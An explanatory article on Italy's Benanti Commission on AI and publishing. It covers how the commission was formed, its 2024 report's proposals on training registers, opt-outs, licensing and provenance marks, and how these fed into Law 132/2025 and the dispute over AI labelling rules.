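# Italy's Benanti Commission on artificial intelligence and the information sector

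## How the commission was set up and how its report reached Parliament

The Benanti Commission is an advisory group in the office of Italy's prime minister that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects journalism and publishing. Its official name is the Commission on Artificial Intelligence for Information, and the Italian press at first called it the "algorithms commission". Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, became its chair on 5 January 2024. The group delivered a report that March. A month later the cabinet approved a bill that became Italy's first general law on AI, and two members of the government have since credited their own advisers with shaping it.

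The Benanti Commission belongs to the Department for Information and Publishing, the branch of the prime minister's office that handles public support for the press. Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary (a junior minister) in charge of the department, set it up in autumn 2023. The commission cannot make rules. Walter Ferri, in L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Algoritmi*, described it as essentially a think tank whose specialists tell the department where the new technology causes trouble for the news business, and whose advice the government is free to ignore. Barachini gave it two subjects. One was copyright, and the other was the originality of journalists' work and editorial responsibility. He said its observations on copyright might become the basis of a legislative proposal.

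The commission began work on 24 October 2023, according to *AI and media*, a notice from Studio Legale Finocchiaro, the law firm of Professor Giusella Finocchiaro, a commission member. Its first task was to produce a report for the government. Benanti also seems to have been a member from early on, since Barachini said in January 2024 that he had come to know him over "months of work".

### The change of chair

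The first chair Barachini appointed was Giuliano Amato, an 85-year-old former prime minister and former president of the Constitutional Court. Much of the reaction was mockery. Boing Boing ran the headline *Italy appoints 85-year-old with no AI knowledge to head AI commission* (2023), and Italian social media users joked about his first day at work. Davide Carboni, a company founder who teaches at LUISS university, criticized the appointment as a sign that the government saw only risks in AI and wanted to slow innovation. A writer for nss magazine, after quoting Carboni, pointed out that Amato would chair the group and not direct it, and thought the choice served partly to reassure worried professions.

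At her year-end press conference on 4 January 2024, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni said that Amato's appointment had not been her initiative. Relations between the two were already poor, and Amato had said publicly that Italian democracy was at risk if the country drifted towards the positions of Hungary and Poland. He resigned the day after the press conference, for reasons that had little to do with his age. By Ferri's account, he told the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* that he left because of Meloni's criticism more than for any technical reason.

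Barachini named Benanti as the successor within hours. ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024) noted that Benanti was the only Italian among the 38 experts on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. He also advised Pope Francis on AI. Barachini said he hoped an initial report would soon go to Meloni and his colleague Alessio Butti.

### A second committee under another undersecretary

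Butti, the undersecretary for technological innovation, had his own AI committee. According to a decree of the prime minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026), the office created the committee on 13 October 2023, eleven days before the Benanti Commission started work, to advise Butti on national AI strategy. Its main product was the Italian AI strategy for 2024–2026, published in July 2024. Benanti also sat on this committee.

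Butti had more authority over AI than his fellow undersecretary Barachini. He had held the prime minister's delegated powers over AI since November 2022, while Barachini was responsible for the press. Barachini could therefore commission advice on AI and copyright, but Butti's department was preparing AI policy for the whole government. They also came from different coalition parties, Butti from Meloni's Brothers of Italy and Barachini from Forza Italia, which Silvio Berlusconi founded.

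Ferri thought the arrangement might well be counterproductive, because one group would be redundant if Benanti brought the two into line, and he would be serving two masters if he did not. Barachini's plan to send the report to Butti suggests that he, at least, saw the two efforts as connected. When an interviewer asked Benanti how he managed to sit on so many commissions, he compared himself to a spinning top, which falls over if it stops.

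### The hearings and the 2024 report

The Benanti Commission published its findings as the *Relazione sull'attività svolta* ("Report on the work carried out"), signed on 25 March 2024 and called the 2024 report from here on. Between November 2023 and January 2024 it heard seven parties, in this order:

- FIEG, the newspaper publishers' federation
- FNSI, the journalists' union
- the Order of Journalists, the profession's statutory body
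- Google
- Meta
- Fontanarosa, a journalist
- Microsoft

A blockchain research group at the Politecnico di Milano also contributed, and put a digital time stamp on the finished document.

The commission gave the press and the large technology companies roughly equal representation at its hearings. It did not hear from OpenAI, although the 2024 report mentions the New York Times lawsuit over ChatGPT and OpenAI's view that good models need copyrighted training material. The list of those heard also includes neither a group representing readers nor AGCOM, the independent communications regulator, which had already written the criteria for what online platforms owe publishers for using their articles.

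In its 2024 report, the Benanti Commission called for a training register, in which AI developers would keep an updated list of the copyrighted news content they train on. It also called for provenance marks showing who issued a piece of editorial content and when, monitoring of fair payment to publishers, platform policies against manipulated content before elections, and a national AI authority or agency. The commission presented these as urgent first steps rather than a finished programme.

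### The European law in the background

Nearly all of this overlapped with the AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state without a national law, so Italy could add to the AI Act only where EU law left room. The AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which develop AI systems or models and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. A company that sells a general-purpose language model is a provider and must, for instance, publish a summary of the model's training content. A newspaper that drafts articles with that model is a deployer and must tell readers about certain AI-generated texts. Each member state must also name authorities to enforce the rules.

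The AI Act was still a draft when the Benanti Commission wrote its 2024 report, which relies on a compromise text of 26 January 2024. The European Parliament approved the regulation on 13 March, twelve days before the report was signed, and the Council approved it on 21 May. It entered into force on 1 August, with most duties applying only later. The commission recommended that Italy name a national authority at once rather than wait.

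The risk in moving early was that Italian and European rules would not match. In June 2024, Parliament's researchers reported one mismatch in their briefing *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Senato della Repubblica, 2024). The government's bill defined an AI "model" differently from the AI Act, and the researchers advised Parliament to consider aligning the two definitions.

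### From bill to law

The cabinet approved the AI bill on 23 April 2024, and the government presented it to the Senate on 20 May as bill 1146. It remained there for ten months. EU procedure may have been one cause of the delay, since a member state must send certain draft technical rules to the European Commission and wait at least three months before adopting them. The legal scholar Burelli presumes that Italy sent the text in summer 2024, which would have ruled out adoption before about December. In November the European Commission replied with a detailed opinion, which it issues when it doubts that a draft complies with EU law.

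Razzante (2024) blamed the coalition in *La guerra nel centrodestra per il controllo dei media*. He wrote that Brothers of Italy wanted to run AI policy without much involvement from its allies, and that Forza Italia had tacitly accepted this in exchange for control over television. This is a commentator's interpretation, and he offers no documents to support it.

The two Senate committees in charge of the AI bill reported their text on 19 March 2025 (Senato della Repubblica, *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025), and the Senate passed it the next day. The Chamber of Deputies amended it as bill 2316 on 25 June, so it returned to the Senate, which gave final approval on 17 September. It became Law 132/2025, dated 23 September, and has been in force since 10 October 2025. The text had grown from 26 articles to 28 and left a good deal to later government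 decrees. A draft of one such decree, on the powers of the national AI authorities and on AI in training and education, reached Parliament only on 3 July 2026 (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026).

### How much of the report went into the bill

Barachini has made the largest claim, telling reporters in autumn 2024 that the Benanti Commission had produced a very substantial report and that this had gone into the AI bill, according to the news agency Adnkronos. He said the results were copyright protection, transparency about AI-made content, and a new crime of spreading deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

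Butti gave a different account in an interview with Astorri, published as *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale* on the day Law 132/2025 took effect. He said that the work of his own strategy committee had "in good part" entered the bill, and he did not mention the Benanti Commission. Both men may be right about different chapters of the law, which covers health care, defence and industrial policy as well as the media, but each had an interest in claiming credit.

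The order of events gives some support to Barachini's claim about copyright. *Intervento di apertura* (2024), a speech of 12 March 2024 that was evidently Butti's, set out the main points of the coming bill, which were political responsibility for AI in the prime minister's office, a supervisory agency, funds for research and start-ups, and data protection. It did not list copyright. Six weeks later, the cabinet approved a text with a chapter on protecting users and on copyright. The 2024 report came between the speech and the approval. This timing is only suggestive, because the speaker said that the bill would cover other areas too, and a copyright chapter may already have existed in draft. The claim looks weaker on deepfakes, because the 2024 report's list of main measures contains no new criminal offence.

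The two departments discussed copyright while the bill was being prepared. Creatori di Futuro's *La fabbrica (AI) di San Pietro*, a repost of a *Fortune Italia* article from spring 2024, mentions a *confronto* on the bill between Barachini's department and Butti's, "in particular on copyright". The Italian word can mean anything from an exchange of views to a confrontation, and the article doesn't give either side's position, so it doesn't establish that there was a dispute.

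Benanti's own account, in the same article, is the most modest. He called the work of such a commission "pre-political" and said that both of his groups had analysed the situation with scientific expertise and offered politicians the means to decide, but had gone no further. He thought the bill contained important steps forward and gave as an example the protection of minors, which was not one of the 2024 report's main proposals.

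### What the body did next

Benanti expected to continue the commission's work. He told *Fortune Italia* that the publishing group would meet again. In *Il giornalismo di fronte alle sfide dell'AI*, a talk from shortly before the European elections of June 2024, he described the 2024 report as a first, interim one and said that more hearings were scheduled.

It is unclear whether those hearings took place. The commission does not seem to have produced a second report, and the department does not appear to have announced its renewal or closure. In April 2026 Barachini's party, Forza Italia, listed the creation of the Benanti Commission among its achievements in *Dalla parte dell'informazione* (2026), a leaflet on its media policy. The leaflet also mentions the group's aims and the deepfake offence, but no later work by the group. The most likely explanation is that the group lapsed once the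 bill was before Parliament.

Other bodies have continued or begun work on the subject. On 6 May 2026 Butti appointed a new committee of thirteen to update the national strategy for 2026–2028. Benanti is a member, and the decree lists him under his university without mentioning the Benanti Commission. The members work unpaid and under official secrecy, until 31 January 2027 at the latest unless Butti recalls them. Three weeks later AGCOM set up a technical round table on pluralism and copyright on platforms that use AI (AGCOM, *Istituzione di un tavolo tecnico per la garanzia del pluralismo*, 2026). In July 2026 Barachini said that government advertisements must use human actors and voices and must declare any use of AI (Italpress, *Barachini "Solo attori e voci umane negli spot istituzionali"*, 2026).

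## Copyright: should AI developers have to list the news content they train on?

The training register was the 2024 report's most demanding proposal for AI developers. The Benanti Commission wanted it because EU copyright law lets newspapers keep their articles out of AI training, but newspapers have almost no way to check whether developers comply.

### The mining exception and the opt-out

Copying an article normally requires the rights holder's permission. Training a language model involves copying on a very large scale. The developer selects texts, converts them into a common format, sometimes uploads them to a platform, and runs software that extracts and analyses the data. The 2024 report describes these steps in its appendix and concludes that they are lawful only with the rights holder's consent or under a legal exception.

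The relevant copyright exception covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) has two versions of it. Article 3 covers scientific research by non-profit bodies, and Article 4 is open to anyone, including companies that train commercial models. Italy added both to its 1941 copyright law as Articles 70-ter and 70-quater.

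A developer that relies on Article 4 must have lawful access to the text, so it may not get round a paywall. The rights holder must also not have opted out by reserving the use. The directive requires publishers to opt out "in an appropriate manner", for example in machine-readable form if the content is on the open web. Many do so with a file on their website that lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) they want to keep out.

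The default therefore favours the developer. A newspaper that does not opt out has in effect allowed mining of whatever it publishes openly, and the developer owes it nothing. The 2024 report lists a negotiated payment among the conditions of the exception, but Article 4 does not require one. Payment becomes possible only when a publisher opts out, because it can then sell its permission.

The Berne Convention and later copyright treaties also limit copyright exceptions in general. An exception may apply only in special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and may not unreasonably harm the rights holder. A publisher could use this test against a model that produces substitutes for its articles, but that case would be harder to win than one about a developer ignoring an opt-out.

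### The case for a register

To enforce an opt-out, a publisher has to sue in civil court and allege that a developer copied its work. The developer can then plead the exception. But only the developer knows what it copied. A chatbot sometimes reproduces an article closely enough to reveal the copying, but a model can also train on a whole archive without its output ever revealing it. The 2024 report attributes the weakness of existing rights mainly to this imbalance of technical knowledge and information.

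The Benanti Commission therefore wanted a national law to make the training register compulsory. Publishers could then check for unlawful use and keep control of their content. The commission also expected this to protect the jobs of the journalists who produce it.

The duty would extend to other companies in the supply chain. According to a footnote, these should for now include deployers, subject to concerns about international competitiveness. This part is poorly thought out, because a newspaper that only drafts articles with a model it has bought does not know what the developer trained it on. A register makes sense for a deployer that trains the model further on its own material, but the 2024 report does not make that distinction.

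The commission also left the form of the register open, asking only that the law take account of existing technology and set a sustainable interval for updates. Turrini (2024), an Italian lawyer and journalist who published a critique three weeks after the 2024 report, pointed out that developers might have to keep the texts in full or merely list them. Keeping them in full would create another copy of every newspaper archive. The commission did not specify who could consult the register either, although publishers would need some access for it to serve its purpose.

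### What one newspaper would learn

The AI Act already imposes a weaker duty of this kind, requiring providers to summarise their training content. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed", but under the draft recital quoted in the 2024 report it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The final regulation kept this recital in substance. Providers can list their main data collections and describe other sources in narrative form, and the recital allows for the protection of trade secrets. The European Commission is more specific about websites in its July 2025 template. It asks providers to list the top 10 per cent of the domain names they scraped, measured by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies.

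An imaginary regional newspaper has 300,000 articles online and opted out in January 2024. A developer copied 200,000 of them in 2022 and another 20,000 in 2025, ignoring the opt-out. The developer also got some articles from a public collection of web pages that somebody else had assembled.

The publisher would learn from the AI Act summary that the developer had used the public collection. It might also find its own domain name there, if its site was large enough to be listed. It would not learn which articles the developer took, so it could not distinguish the 2022 copying, which was probably lawful because no opt-out existed, from the 2025 copying, which was not.

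A register listing each article with the date of copying would identify the 20,000 articles and give the publisher a claim. But if the entry gave only the newspaper's name, the publisher would know for certain that its archive was in the training data but would know little else. Most of the register's advantage over the summary depends on details the Benanti Commission did not settle.

The example also helps in judging one of Turrini's main objections. She thought the register was of limited use because she did not see how authors could opt out once training was over. She is right about the finished model, since a developer cannot easily remove one newspaper's influence without training again. The register would still help with the 20,000 articles, because it would prove that the developer had ignored an earlier opt-out. It would also warn publishers that had not yet opted out to do so before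 the next model. The 2024 report partly gives this answer, since it expects developers to update the register as publishers sign licences or ask for exclusion. But it has no answer for the 200,000 articles copied in 2022, because the register would only document copying to which the publisher could no longer object.

An article-level register would be a heavy burden for developers. They would have to pick out the news items from enormous collections of web pages and work out which are under copyright, even though the same agency story may appear on hundreds of sites. The register would also reveal how they assemble their training data, which they may regard as a trade secret.

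### Lost readers and the demand for good data

The newspaper publishers had complaints that a register would not address. FIEG told the Benanti Commission that chatbots tend to repeat portions of articles, producing "pervasive" copies. It also worried about advertising, because it expected the links to publishers' sites that search engines have traditionally shown to give way to answers that keep readers on the AI company's own site. According to the 2024 report, news aggregators had already done some of this damage by repackaging articles for readers in exchange for their personal data. Some of those the commission heard also feared unfair competition for advertising from outlets that produce most of their content with AI.

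FIEG's point about traffic was a forecast, for which the report gives no figures, but it concerns a problem separate from training. An AI search service can fetch an article when a user asks a question, summarize it, and leave the reader with no reason to visit the newspaper, even if no model was trained on the article. Even a complete training register would not record this use, so regulators have had to address it by other means. In February 2026 AGCOM, Italy's coordinator for the EU's Digital Services Act, planned to report Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with generated text, to the European Commission. Law 132/2025 does not change AGCOM's role as coordinator.

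The developers who appeared before the Benanti Commission stressed that generative AI needs good training material, such as professional journalism, and said they were working on ways to protect publishers. Google cited a tool, available since September 2023, that let publishers decide whether their content went into Bard, its chatbot at the time. The News Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, had found that developers widely use news content, generally without permission. Each side had an interest in what it said, but they agreed that journalism is valuable for training, which helps the publishers' case for payment more than it helps the developers.

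In its 2024 report, the Commission expected further guidance from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 1 September 2026 the United States government sided with the developers, asking the court to declare that training a model on protected texts does not infringe copyright (Sarzana, 2026, *Fair use di Stato*). Such a ruling would not release developers from the European opt-out. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and its recitals apply this to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

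### Making it easier to refuse, and to sell

The Benanti Commission also wanted to simplify the opt-out. Italian newspapers print the words *riproduzione riservata* ("reproduction reserved") under their articles, and the 2024 report proposed a similar standard phrase that would exclude an article from AI training. A publisher could then opt out with all developers at once, instead of blocking each crawler separately. It could also put matching clauses in its contracts with subscribers and business customers. The phrase would be of little use unless crawlers could recognize it, so publishers and developers would have to agree on a machine-readable version.

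The Benanti Commission compared its measures with proposals from a French authors' society, the Société des Auteurs et Compositeurs Dramatiques. Like the commission, the society asked for a quick opt-out, but it also wanted developers to obtain authors' consent to the specific use before training. Authors' contracts with producers would include a clause letting authors object to AI use of their work. The commission's measures leave the choice to the rights holder, which the 2024 report takes to be the publisher for newspapers, so a journalist would have no separate say if the publisher licensed the archive.

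An easier opt-out may lead more publishers to use it. The Benanti Commission said it did not want a "mass opt-out", because this would seriously affect the quality of AI models. Turrini replied that once the law strengthens the right to opt out, only the law itself can prevent all rights holders from claiming it. Nothing in the 2024 report would prevent a mass opt-out. The report argues instead that publishers will refuse free use in order to sell licences, and that the resulting market will benefit both publishers and AI developers.

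By early 2024, the Associated Press had licensed part of its archive to OpenAI, while the Guardian, the New York Times, CNN and the BBC were blocking OpenAI's crawlers. These are large organizations that publish in English. A developer has much less reason to negotiate with a small Italian newspaper and might do without its content.

Collective licensing could help here, since one body would negotiate for many publishers. The 2024 report recommends it, along with model contracts, but does not specify prices, permitted uses or how publishers would divide the money. Turrini therefore found the licences empty. She mentioned standard-essential patents as a possible model. These patents cover technology that every manufacturer needs to meet an industry standard, and their owners are under a kind of obligation to license them at agreed rates.

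The appendix mentions compulsory licences among the tools that legislators use when one party is much weaker than the other, but the Benanti Commission did not recommend them, so Turrini's criticism still applies. A compulsory licence would solve the problem of the mass opt-out, because publishers could charge for training but could no longer refuse it. It would also take away the control that the register was supposed to protect. Italy could hardly introduce one alone, because the right to refuse comes from an EU directive.

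Turrini thought developers could not pay for training data under traditional criteria because the cost would be unsustainable, but she gave no estimate.

### Naming sources and fair compensation

The Benanti Commission also wanted AI answers to identify their sources, as far as the technology allows. Readers could then use the sources to check an answer, and some might click through to the newspaper. Identifying sources is feasible with retrieval-augmented generation, because the system looks up documents before writing an answer from them and can list what it found. It is much harder when the answer comes from patterns the model learned in training, because these can't be traced to particular articles.

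The other proposal was to monitor fair compensation and perhaps extend it to AI. Article 43-bis of Italy's copyright law requires online services such as search engines and social networks to pay publishers fair compensation for using their journalistic publications. Under AGCOM's 2023 criteria, a publisher can receive up to 70 per cent of the advertising revenue the service earns from its content, after deducting what the publisher earns from readers the service sends to its site. An AI service that sends few readers would have little to deduct, but it would be difficult to work out how much of its revenue came from any one newspaper. According to the 2024 report, this would require tracing AI output to specific articles automatically and in real time.

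The legal basis was also uncertain. In judgment 18790/2023 the Lazio regional administrative court asked the EU Court of Justice whether Article 43-bis was compatible with the copyright directive and with EU law generally. The Benanti Commission said that any assessment of the measure had to take the referral into account, and Turrini thought it pointless to discuss an extension before the EU court had answered. A ruling against Article 43-bis would remove the scheme the commission hoped to build on, and even a favourable ruling would not by itself extend the scheme to AI companies or solve the problem of tracing.

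The commission's wider argument for compensation applies even if no one breaks the law. It warned that the businesses that hold copyrights might fail while copyright itself survives. It reasoned that if AI systems compete with the cultural industries and impoverish them, AI will eventually have less good material to draw on and its output will get worse. This long-term prediction is plausible, but the 2024 report offers no evidence of how large the effect would be or how soon it would come.

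### What Law 132/2025 did

Law 132/2025 does not provide for a training register, a standard no-training notice, licensing schemes, source names in AI answers or compensation for AI use. The copyright protection that Barachini credited to the commission consists mostly of other provisions.

Article 25 amends the copyright law to specify that copyright protects works of *human* creativity, including those made with the help of AI if they result from the author's intellectual work. It also adds Article 70-septies on mining, which allows people to use AI models and systems, including generative ones, to copy and extract from material they can lawfully access, in accordance with Articles 70-ter and 70-quater. The Berne Convention continues to apply.

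Most of this repeats existing law, but the new article favours developers by making clear that in Italy the mining exception extends to generative AI, which publishers might otherwise have disputed. Publishers can still opt out, and they can use the reference to the Berne Convention to argue that training must not damage the normal exploitation of their work.

Publishers gained more from Article 26, which makes it a criminal offence to mine works in breach of Articles 70-ter and 70-quater. A developer that ignores a valid opt-out therefore risks prosecution as well as a civil claim. Prosecutors can demand records that a newspaper could never obtain by asking, so an investigation might reveal some of what a register would list. An investigation would still need grounds for suspicion, though, and Italian prosecutors may struggle to reach a company that did its copying abroad.

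Article 16 was the remaining way to create a register. It instructs the government to regulate the use of data, algorithms and mathematical methods for training AI. The government must define the rights and duties of whoever wants to use them, provide for damages, injunctions and penalties, and send disputes to the specialized business courts. But the article also forbids duties beyond those in the AI Act in areas the Act covers, and Article 3 applies the same restriction to the whole law. Since the AI Act already regulates what providers of general-purpose models must disclose about training content, a compulsory register for them would almost certainly be an additional duty. A decree could still make it easier for publishers to sue.

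The government does not appear to have adopted a decree under Article 16. It had until 10 October 2026, or until 9 December if the timing of Parliament's review triggered a sixty-day extension. The two AI decrees that the cabinet preliminarily approved in June dealt instead with security, the training of people, and civil and criminal liability, according to Sky TG24's *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA. Piantedosi* (2026).

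Two decrees that have since become law may nevertheless affect publishers. Legislative Decree 160/2026 introduces a presumption in civil cases that a violation caused the damage, as explained in NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The 2024 report mentioned presumptions as a way to help the weaker party. If this one applies to copyright claims, it will help a newspaper that can already prove the violation. The Benanti Commission wanted the register to help with that proof.

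Legislative Decree 179/2026, in force since 23 October, may give AI developers a new argument for keeping their lists of training sources private. The decree extends trade-secret protection to the components used in training algorithms, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*. The argument would apply if those components include the selection of training texts.

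## Marking content: should human work be certified or AI output labelled?

Readers may be unable to tell whether an article or recording came from a newsroom or a machine. To address this, the Benanti Commission mainly proposed that journalists certify their own work. The government's AI bill would instead have required broadcasters to label AI content, but the Senate removed that rule after the European Commission objected.

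### Four different techniques

The 2024 report uses the word "marking" loosely. It even calls a certificate on human work a "watermark", a term engineers normally use for a signal hidden inside AI output. The debate involves four techniques:

| Technique | Who applies it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Publisher, broadcaster or platform | AI made or altered this content | Anyone who wants to deceive leaves it off |
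| Watermark | Provider of the AI system | This output came from a particular system | Editing can remove it, and other systems may not add one |
| Provenance mark | Publisher or journalist | Who issued the content, when, and whether it has changed | It does not reveal how the content was made |
| Detection after the fact | Anyone with the software | AI probably made this content | It makes errors in both directions |

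Watermarks are easier to hide in images than in text. An image has millions of pixels that software can alter invisibly. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model creates by slightly favouring certain words. A short text has too few words to show the pattern clearly, and paraphrasing can destroy it.

### Why the commission preferred to certify human work

At the hearings, publishers and journalists asked for marks on AI content. The developers said they were working together on a common way to identify artificial photos and videos, and that Google was also building its own system. The Benanti Commission supported this work, but thought recognizing AI content was much harder than certifying human content. Turrini doubted that the Commission had made clear which AI outputs should be traceable.

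The commission had good reason at the time to distrust tools for detecting AI-written text. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. In OpenAI's tests, it identified 26 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. If 100 out of 1,000 articles were AI-written, a tool with those error rates would flag 26 of them along with 81 human articles, so about three quarters of the flagged articles would be human work.

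Detectors have improved since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector they tested made very few errors on medium-length and long passages. The commission's argument is therefore weaker when applied to long articles, but not when applied to headlines or short posts.

The 2024 report recommends a standardized certificate for human work. Journalists would digitally sign what they produce, and anyone could check the signature, much as people check a banknote. The commission considered blockchain one of the most promising technologies for this. A blockchain is a shared digital record whose earlier entries are very hard to alter. The marks were meant to show that content really came from a news publisher, establish who created and owned it, and make someone answerable for it.

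The report gives three examples. ANSAcheck uses a blockchain to certify that a story originated with the news agency ANSA. Verify, an open protocol from the American broadcaster Fox, registers articles and images in a similar way and lets publishers set automatic conditions for AI companies that want to use them, so it could also serve as a licensing tool. C2PA is an industry standard that attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a file. The commission considered it well advanced but noted emerging limits, including in cybersecurity.

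### One article and one changed word

Suppose a local newspaper publishes an article containing the sentence "The mayor denied taking the money". The newspaper certifies the article in three steps, and a reader can then check it.

1. The newspaper's software computes a hash, a short string derived from the whole text. With SHA-256, a common method, the string has 64 characters however long the article is. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can in practice find a second text that matches it.
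2. The newspaper signs the hash with a private key that only it holds. A public certificate links the matching public key to the newspaper.
3. A time-stamping service adds the date and time to the hash and signs the result, or the newspaper records the hash on a blockchain. The article itself can stay on the newspaper's own server.
4. A reader's software computes the hash of the copy on the reader's screen, compares it with the signed one, and checks the signature with the public key.

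Somebody now changes "denied" to "admitted" and reposts the article. The new text has a completely different hash, so the check fails. The reader learns that this is not the text the newspaper signed, but not which word changed or who changed it. The check would also fail if a website had only altered the quotation marks.

A successful check proves that somebody with the newspaper's key signed this exact text, and that the text existed by the stated time. It does not prove that a person wrote the text, because a reporter could paste in a chatbot's article and sign it, and the check would still succeed. It would also succeed if the reporter had made up the mayor's denial.

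The commission therefore expected too much when it presented the certificate as a way to distinguish human work from AI work. The certificate serves the other purposes fairly well, above all by making the issuer answerable. It gives weaker evidence of authorship, because a rival site could copy the article and sign it with its own key. The newspaper could then point to its earlier time stamp, if it had registered the article promptly.

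The banknote comparison fails when the mark is missing. A euro note without security features is a forgery because every genuine note has them, but most genuine journalism has no provenance mark, and people often share it as a screenshot or pasted text. A missing mark would be suspicious only if nearly all publishers used marks and nearly all platforms displayed them.

The 2024 report itself carries a time stamp from the Politecnico di Milano and Benanti's digital signature, made with an electronic identity card. According to a footnote, the signature guarantees that the declared person or body produced the document, but it proves only that someone used Benanti's card to sign it.

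### Do the marks survive, and do labels work?

Provenance marks often disappear when people share content. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and they had to open the description to find out. This was one video, but an authentic news clip with the same kind of record would face the same problem. A blockchain entry survives because it is stored separately from the file. However, the reader has to know where to look, and a platform that compresses the video changes its hash, so it no longer matches the entry.

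The evidence on AI labels is mixed. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. When a headline was labelled as AI-generated, people rated it as less accurate and were less willing to share it, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision.

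Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and a label naming AI as the author made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the label. Labelling may therefore reduce trust in an honest newspaper somewhat without protecting readers much from persuasive propaganda. Neither experiment used Italian participants or television news, so the results are only a rough guide to what an Italian broadcasting label would have done.

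The Benanti Commission had evidence of public demand. The polling firm Bva Doxa surveyed a representative sample of Italian adults on 17–20 January 2024, and the 2024 report gives these results:

- 89 per cent wanted to know how to verify the news they read or hear, but only 33 per cent were very interested.
- 87 per cent thought AI could help create false news that is ever harder to spot.
- 65 per cent thought AI could help to check the quality of information.
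- 61 per cent trusted television and radio, 55 per cent the press, 44 per cent the internet and 23 per cent social networks.

At least half of the sample must have expected AI both to worsen the problem and to help with it. The survey supports offering people some means of verification, but it does not test whether they would use a provenance mark or understand it correctly. The 33 per cent is probably a better guide to likely use than the 89 per cent.

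### Disinformation and the request to platforms

The commission saw marking partly as a defence against disinformation. It expected generative AI to make false stories and deepfakes easier to produce, and personalized feeds to divide the public further. Some of the parties it heard replied that algorithms could also help platforms find and moderate such material. According to the 2024 report, stopping false content before it goes viral and having a shared method of verification are crucial to fighting disinformation.

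Provenance marks help most when someone impersonates a news organization, because readers can check whether ANSA issued a story. They help much less with an anonymous recording of a candidate, because nobody has presented it as coming from a newsroom.

With elections approaching, the commission asked platforms to adopt effective policies against manipulated text, audio and video, but it set no deadline and proposed no way to check the result. EU law left it little room to demand more. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on online platforms, already requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections. The report quotes the recital under which member states should not add national requirements in the areas the DSA covers. It also cites the 2022 EU code on disinformation, in which 34 signatories accepted 44 commitments. The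 request therefore added political pressure to duties and promises that mostly existed already.

### Article 23 of the AI bill

The government chose labels for AI output, saying that users needed a way to recognize it. Article 23 of the AI bill would have amended Italy's code on audiovisual media. The June 2024 briefing by the Senato della Repubblica gives the details.

The rule covered news and other informational content from television and radio providers, including streaming and video on demand. If AI had generated or altered the content so that it presented unreal facts as real, the author or rights holder had to add a clearly visible mark with the letters "IA", the Italian abbreviation for AI. Audio needed a spoken announcement or another recognizable signal. The mark had to appear at the start and end of both the broadcast and the content, and again after each advertising break. Openly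 creative, satirical, artistic or fictional works were exempt. AGCOM could fine violators between €10,329 and €258,228.

Video-sharing platforms had separate duties to protect the general public from deceptive informational content made by AI and to let users declare that an uploaded video contained AI material.

The broadcasting rule applied only to content that presented unreal facts as real. A responsible newsroom should not broadcast such content as news, and a dishonest one would be unlikely to label it. The rule also referred to content made with the rights holders' consent, so, read literally, it did not require a label on a deepfake made from stolen footage. It did not cover newspapers, although the article's title mentioned text.

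### The European Commission's objection

Italy notified the bill to the European Commission on 2 August 2024, according to Agrati's *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (2025). The Commission replied with a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814, under notification 2024/0438/IT. Agrati dates the opinion to 4 November, while the Italian Senate's EU policy committee dates it to 5 November.

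The committee's summary lists two objections to Article 23. The European Commission considered that the "IA" mark overlapped with Article 50 of the AI Act and went beyond it. It also could not see how the platforms' duty to protect the public avoided overlapping with the same article.

On 20 November the committee still found no critical problem with the bill's compatibility with EU law. A week later it cited the opinion and EU case law that forbids member states from duplicating a regulation in national law, and it made its approval of the amendments conditional on compliance with the opinion. The Senate deleted Article 23 before passing the bill in March 2025.

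The legal objection to Article 23 is that EU regulations already apply directly in member states. If Italy repeats a regulation's content in a national law, companies may overlook the European source, and national courts may interpret the two texts differently. Stricter Italian duties would also split the single market. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, therefore considered it urgent to delete the labelling rule. She thought the platform rules were unlawful even if they added nothing to the AI Act, because they pursued the same aims. She acknowledged some doubt about whether the AI Act fully harmonizes national law, since it leaves member states some discretion in several places.

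The case for a national rule is better than this suggests. Under Article 50(6) of the AI Act, the duties in Article 50 do not affect other transparency obligations that national law places on deployers. A broadcaster that uses AI is a deployer, so Italy could have argued that this clause protected its labelling rule. The European Commission could have replied that the clause protects different obligations, such as informing employees, but not stricter versions of the duties already in Article 50. Neither Burelli nor Agrati discusses the clause, and no court has had to decide the question for Article 23.

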